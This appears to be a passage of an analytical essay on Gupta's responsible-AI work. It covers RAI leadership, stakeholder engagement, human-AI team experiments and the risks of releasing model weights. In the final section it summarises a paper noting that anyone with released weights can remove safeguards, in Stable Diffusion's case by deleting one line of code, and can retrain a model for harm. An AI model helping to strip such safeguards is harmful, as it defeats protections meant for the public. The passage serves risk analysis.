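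A company with many divisions could supply some of that evidence. It could introduce the programme in half of them, chosen at random, and in the rest a year or two later. Throughout, independent staff would count failures per system and their cost in every division. According to PwC's *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, little data exists on how often AI incidents happen or what they cost companies, which makes it hard for executives to decide whether to invest. It is reasonable to believe that RAI helps companies find some faults earlier, because looking for faults is a large part of the work, but it has not yet been shown to improve returns.

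### Who should be in charge

Gupta and his co-authors also held that the person in charge of RAI needs technical skill. A leader who can't read the results of a fairness test has to take the engineers' or the vendor's word for them. BCG says that 55% of AI failures stem from third-party tools, and that a fifth of the organisations using such tools don't evaluate their risks. A leader with technical training is better able to notice when a vendor has tested the wrong thing.

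MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue* reports that only 31% of organisations in the 2022 survey had technical leaders, such as a chief information officer, in charge of RAI. That sample had 1,202 respondents because it included extra surveys in Africa and China. The figure is based on job titles, which are a rough guide to skill. A chief risk officer may have trained as an engineer, and a chief information officer may know little about machine learning.

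A more basic objection is that RAI may not be mainly technical. MIT Sloan Management Review asked 20 experts whether executives usually think of it as a technology issue. Eight agreed, three disagreed and nine took neither side. Several thought executives put too much faith in technical fixes. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute said some executives see a problem they can solve with "statistical tests or good-quality data".

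Ruster's review supports this, identifying four common barriers to RAI: the belief that technology is neutral, staff's lack of power to act, work divided among so many people that nobody feels responsible, and the organisation's culture. Technical remedies such as toolkits and checklists change a model or a procedure, but not the company's purposes and incentives, where much of the trouble starts. Someone also has to win over the board, and a speaker at an industry event said communication and relationship building were as vital as technical expertise, according to techUK's *Want to be a responsible AI practitioner?*.

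Gupta was probably right to ask for technical skill, but companies should treat it as a minimum. The leader has to know enough to ask for error rates by group and to recognise an evasive answer. A deputy can run the tests, but the leader has to be senior enough to stop a launch. A company that has to choose between a brilliant engineer with no authority and a senior executive who is willing to learn should therefore usually pick the executive.

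### Why RAI staff lack authority

Ruster describes a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist, but that their main difficulty was lacking the power to resolve them. Many decided not to act because they couldn't afford to lose their job, feared being blacklisted or depended on their employer for a visa. Rigid hierarchies made it harder to object, and some engineers also found it harder to object in friendly workplaces.

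In an earlier study that Ruster also cites, Rakova and colleagues interviewed RAI practitioners and found that their work was fragile because it relied on individuals' own resources and influence. Much of it was voluntary or went unrecognised. Companies tended to react to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, instead of acting beforehand.

In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022), Gupta said burnout was becoming more common in responsible AI teams. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, described regular breakdowns there and eventually took medical leave.

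Gupta's answer was to get backing from senior leaders, which he had already put first in his 2021 essay on building an ethics team. The BCG programme makes that backing more definite through named roles, a senior council and a route for complaints. Funding RAI before scaling AI would also give staff a budget before deadlines arrive. These measures suit the problems that Rakova and colleagues found, because the work would no longer depend on volunteers. They do less for the engineer who fears losing a visa, because a council doesn't protect staff from retaliation unless the company also bans punishing people who object. Still, 47% of RAI leaders involved the chief executive, more than double the share among other companies.

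### Which stakeholders to involve, and when

Gupta's third position concerns stakeholders, including people outside the company. In 2023 he, Mills, Kes Sampanthar and Emily Dardaman wrote *Getting stakeholder engagement right in responsible AI* for VentureBeat. They observed that employees, customers and partners have had influence partly because leaders needed their information. As AI supplies more of that information, leaders need these people less and may stop asking them. In *Stop Ignoring Your Stakeholders*, a short summary of the article, Gupta and Dardaman described the temptation to take the easy route of deciding with an AI tool and informing everyone afterwards.

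The four authors adapted a ladder that the housing policy analyst Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. On the lowest rungs, leaders manipulate people or give them inaccurate information. Higher up, they inform people properly or hold listening sessions, and towards the top they share control. The authors didn't think every group belonged at the top, since too many voices can make a decision impossible. They wanted leaders to openly choose a rung for each group before each launch or large jump in an AI system's abilities.

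Leaders would do this in four steps. They select the groups, including ones that are easy to forget, such as local communities and future employees. They educate these groups about the system and tell them honestly how much influence they will have. They evaluate the plan by looking for gaps, for instance by asking who has no say. Then they integrate the responses, using surveys to reach many people and conversations to get more detail.

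Suppose a bank wants AI to make the first decision on each loan application. It might inform all its customers, consult loan officers on which cases the system is likely to get wrong, and give a panel of past applicants a say in how appeals work. The panel has to meet while the bank can still change the design. If it first meets a week before launch, its members have little say, even if the bank invited them to help shape the process.

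The authors use content moderation, in which software decides which posts to remove, as their example of timing. They considered engagement essential before launch but thought it might achieve less once the system was judging posts at superhuman speed. They are right that nobody can consult the public on each post. But many people learn how a moderation system treats them only when it removes something they wrote, so the company most needs to hear from them after launch. It can review a sample of appeals every month and change the rules when the same mistake keeps appearing, however fast the software runs.

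The ladder also lets leaders choose the rung. The article's reasons for choosing a high one are mostly benefits to the company: inclusion attracts talent, reassures investors and protects its reputation. Like Gupta's 2019 business argument, these reasons offer little to people the company can safely ignore, such as rejected borrowers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that there is still a wide gap between guidance on involving stakeholders and what commercial developers do. A company could narrow this gap by giving at least one outside group a right that managers can't withdraw when it becomes inconvenient, such as the power to demand a review of the system.

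## Human and machine teams at the BCG Henderson Institute

While advising clients on responsible AI, Gupta also studied how people and AI systems could work as a team. He did this at the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's think tank, whose fellows research a topic for a few years so that the firm can prepare its clients for it. The institute lists him as its fellow in augmented collective intelligence (ACI) from 2023 to 2024, the year he died. Emily Dardaman, his co-author on stakeholder engagement, studied ACI alongside him, according to VentureBeat's *Emily Dardaman, BCG Henderson Institute*. She had spent more than four years at BrightHouse, another part of BCG, studying what makes work meaningful.

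On his fellowship page, *Augmented Collective Intelligence (ACI)*, Gupta set out the idea that well-organised groups of people and machines can solve problems better than either could alone. Each person and machine has different knowledge and a different approach to the problem, so by combining them the group can explore more of the problem and more possible solutions. In a product team, for example, a salesperson may know why customers leave and an engineer what the factory can make, while a language model can read every complaint the company has received.

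Gupta thought most companies couldn't work this way yet, because they organise work around people, treat machines as tools, and don't record how staff deal with each other and with machines, so the machines can't learn from it. The point about records is plausible, since a model that isn't given the reason a manager rejected its draft will probably repeat the mistake. But recording staff conversations is also surveillance, and employees may take their disagreements elsewhere, which would leave out the most useful material. Gupta had discussed employees' privacy in 2021, when he proposed analysing internal forums, but he didn't discuss it here.

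### The hurry to be first

Gupta expected ACI to be the normal way of working within a decade at organisations solving the most complex problems. Companies that mastered it before their competitors could benefit from "winner-take-all dynamics". It is too early to judge the forecast. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of senior executives in which 35% said their companies had adopted AI agents by 2023 and another 44% said they planned to. However, a company can adopt an agent and still use it as a tool.

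The claim about early adopters is hard to reconcile with Gupta's 2022 advice to fund responsible AI before scaling AI. Suppose the first company to master ACI gains $100 million and each later one gains $10 million. If a year spent on governance cuts a company's chance of being first from 50% to 30%, the delay costs it an average of $18 million (0.2 × $90 million). If the governance prevents three failures costing $1 million each, it saves only $3 million. A manager who believes in winner-take-all dynamics therefore has a good financial reason to ignore the advice.

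A better answer is that being first is unlikely to give a company a lasting lead. Competitors can usually rent the same models, and according to Gupta's page, the fellowship would turn ACI into a service for BCG's clients, so many companies could buy the same method. If being first is worth only $10 million more than being later, the same delay costs $2 million, and the governance pays for itself.

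### A planned experiment

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Augmented Collective Intelligence in Collaborative Ideation*, suggested treating AI systems as peers and designed an experiment to see how groups that mix people and language models perform. Members would share ideas through Polis, an online tool where participants submit responses, vote on each other's and see where opinions cluster. Citizens in Taiwan had used Polis to look for agreement on how to regulate Uber, and over 2,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to suggest improvements to their city.

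The questions would get harder as the experiment went on. Researchers would note who suggested ideas, who combined them and who checked facts, and whether those roles moved between people and machines. They could also vary the size of the group, the ratio of people to machines, and whether people knew which participants were machines. Experts would grade answers to the simpler questions, but the authors expected to need new measures for harder ones, such as a question about a company's strategy.

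The paper gives no results, and its design has no machine-only group, so a mixed group's success could be due to its machines alone. Dardaman and Gupta did foresee that several copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and that findings about one model may not hold for the next. They also declined to reserve any permanent role for people, because they expected AI to keep improving. This was a marked change from the 2021 report, which had called superintelligence distant.

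### What counts as a better team

Dardaman and Gupta defined collective intelligence as a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could individually. A team of people and machines therefore has to outperform both the people alone and the machines alone, which researchers call synergy. Augmentation is an easier test because the team has to outperform only the people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Mixed teams beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of either people or AI alone, whichever did better. On that second test, teams did worse at choosing from fixed options (−0.27) than at creating content (+0.19),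 although the gain for content could have been due to chance.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Teams gained 0.46 over the better of the two when the person was stronger, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. In nearly all these experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The accuracy of such a team is:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + rescues − spoils

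Rescues are the share of cases in which the person corrects an AI error, and spoils are the share in which the person overrules a correct AI answer. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and the team 69%, so spoils exceeded rescues by four percentage points. When people who were good at identifying birds worked with an AI that was also right 73% of the time, the team reached 90%, so rescues exceeded spoils by 17 points.

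The formula also shows why synergy gets harder as AI improves. In every hundred cases, a person has 27 errors to correct when the AI is right 73% of the time, but only three when it is right 97% of the time. If the person corrects all three but wrongly overrules the AI in four other cases, the team does worse than the AI alone.

### Where mixed teams win

Newer studies haven't changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Because the new review includes only peer-reviewed work, its results probably apply more to older models than to those of late 2026.

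Some of the clearest losses from combining people and AI are in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compared clinicians with and without AI in six settings, across 8,723 readings of individual cases. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which examined seven clinical datasets, also found that synergy was not guaranteed, especially when the AI was strong. Synergy depended on people knowing when their own judgement was reliable and on people and AI making different mistakes.

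Other tasks have produced clear wins. The table sets two of them beside the earlier experiments on reviews and birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes |
| Coding benchmark | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | Yes |
| Answering questions | Just over a third | About three quarters | 81.7% | Yes |

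The coding figures also come from *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*. The agent solved almost nothing by itself, so people could add a lot. Coding agents have since become much stronger, so the team's advantage may not last.

The question-answering result, from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), is more encouraging for Gupta's idea, because the people were much weaker than the AIs. The 75% in the table is what a team would score if it always picked the better AI for each question. Teams scored higher than that, so they must sometimes have found a right answer that neither AI had given at first. Gupta described something close to this, with several members contributing different pieces.

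*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) likewise reports that people working with AI did better in a data science competition than people or AI alone. In the successful approaches, people decided what to try and spotted poor results, while the AI wrote and ran the analysis quickly. Competitions don't assign methods at random, so the entrants' skill may explain part of the advantage.

### Experiments inside companies

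Company experiments are more realistic but seldom test the AI alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI produced work as good as a pair without it. AI also helped technical and commercial staff propose solutions that drew on both fields. It mainly improved the ideas people started with, while human judgement stayed useful for choosing among them. This supports Gupta's view that a machine can do some of a colleague's work, but doesn't show that the person and the AI did better than the AI would have alone.

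*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,234 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could write, edit and choose images in a shared workspace. Teams with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. When the researchers ran the advertisements on X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

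The agent teams' advertisements were also more alike. That is a problem for ACI, which is supposed to help groups explore more widely, and it fits Dardaman and Gupta's warning about shared blind spots. If a hundred teams use one model, each may produce a better idea than before, but the ideas may be less varied. Ju and Aral didn't find this loss of variety in teams whose messages stayed on task, so it may be avoidable.

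Alibaba tested AI agents in customer service in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an agent on standard enquiries and answered the rest themselves, while the others answered everything. Wang and colleagues found that chats suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. A worker could step in without measurable loss of quality when the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but when software called the worker in because the customer was already upset, ratings fell by 0.93 points and more customers had to get in touch again.

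Workers who stepped in late could repair little of the damage. Those who stepped in on their own initiative limited it, mostly because they did so earlier. They also had more attention for the enquiries they handled themselves, and ratings for those rose slightly. Across all chats, dividing the work made service 3.2% faster with no significant change in quality.

More collaboration isn't always better. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc., in which a procedure for drafting documents together using AI was associated with lower quality. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that adding members could lower performance when nobody coordinated them. Giving teams a shared memory and requiring a named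 member's approval for certain actions helped, most clearly in teams of three.

Gupta was right that companies need to redesign the work, but the gain he expected depends heavily on the task. In the 2026 review, teams that split a task between person and machine came closer to synergy or achieved it more often, though the review describes this as only an association. A company should measure the person, the machine and the team separately before it decides who does what. If the machine performs best alone, a person may still need to supervise it for legal or ethical reasons, but the company shouldn't expect supervision to improve performance.

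### Releasing the weights

A company that builds such teams also has to choose its models, and some suppliers let anyone download theirs. In 2024 Gupta gave a talk called "Balancing Innovation and Safety: Navigating the Dilemma of Open-Sourcing AI Models" at FOSSY, a conference on free and open-source software. The conference's speaker page has no summary of the talk, so the best source for his position is a 2023 paper.

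*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Gupta is listed last among more than twenty authors, under the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Dardaman is also an author. The paper notes that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

Seger and colleagues thought open release had done more good than harm so far, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Their main worries were biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards, which for the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting one line of code. They can also train the model further to make it more dangerous. This costs far less than building a model. Seger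 and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million to train, but no more than six cents to answer a 750-word prompt.

Defenders of open release reply that publishing software helps people find and fix its flaws. The paper accepts this argument for ordinary software, where a patch usually solves the problem and reaches users automatically. Flaws in a model are harder to fix, and users can refuse an update that removes something they want. Developers also cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

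Open release still has benefits. Outsiders can look for faults, adapt a model to needs its developer ignored, and do safety research that requires access to its inner workings. It also spreads control beyond a few large companies, though less than it may seem, because few others can afford to train the most capable models and the original developer can adopt outsiders' improvements.

The authors proposed getting many of these benefits in other ways. A developer can release a model in stages and watch how people misuse it, give vetted researchers deeper access, or pay the public to report dangerous behaviour. But the developer then decides who gets access and may prefer friendly examiners. The authors therefore suggested that an independent body manage researchers' access and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high.

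Before releasing a model's weights, a company should let testers retrain the model for harmful purposes, since others will do the same. It should also say what it hopes to achieve with the release and check whether limited access would be enough. A company that downloads someone else's model gains control over it and can examine it closely, but must maintain the safeguards and install the fixes itself. It needs someone on staff who is responsible for this, because the developer can't do it.

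A company that withholds a model achieves less the sooner others release one as capable. Seger and colleagues note that publication matters less if attackers could get the same capability elsewhere. If a competitor releases a similar model a few months later, withholding has delayed misuse by only those months. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair the systems that the model could attack.
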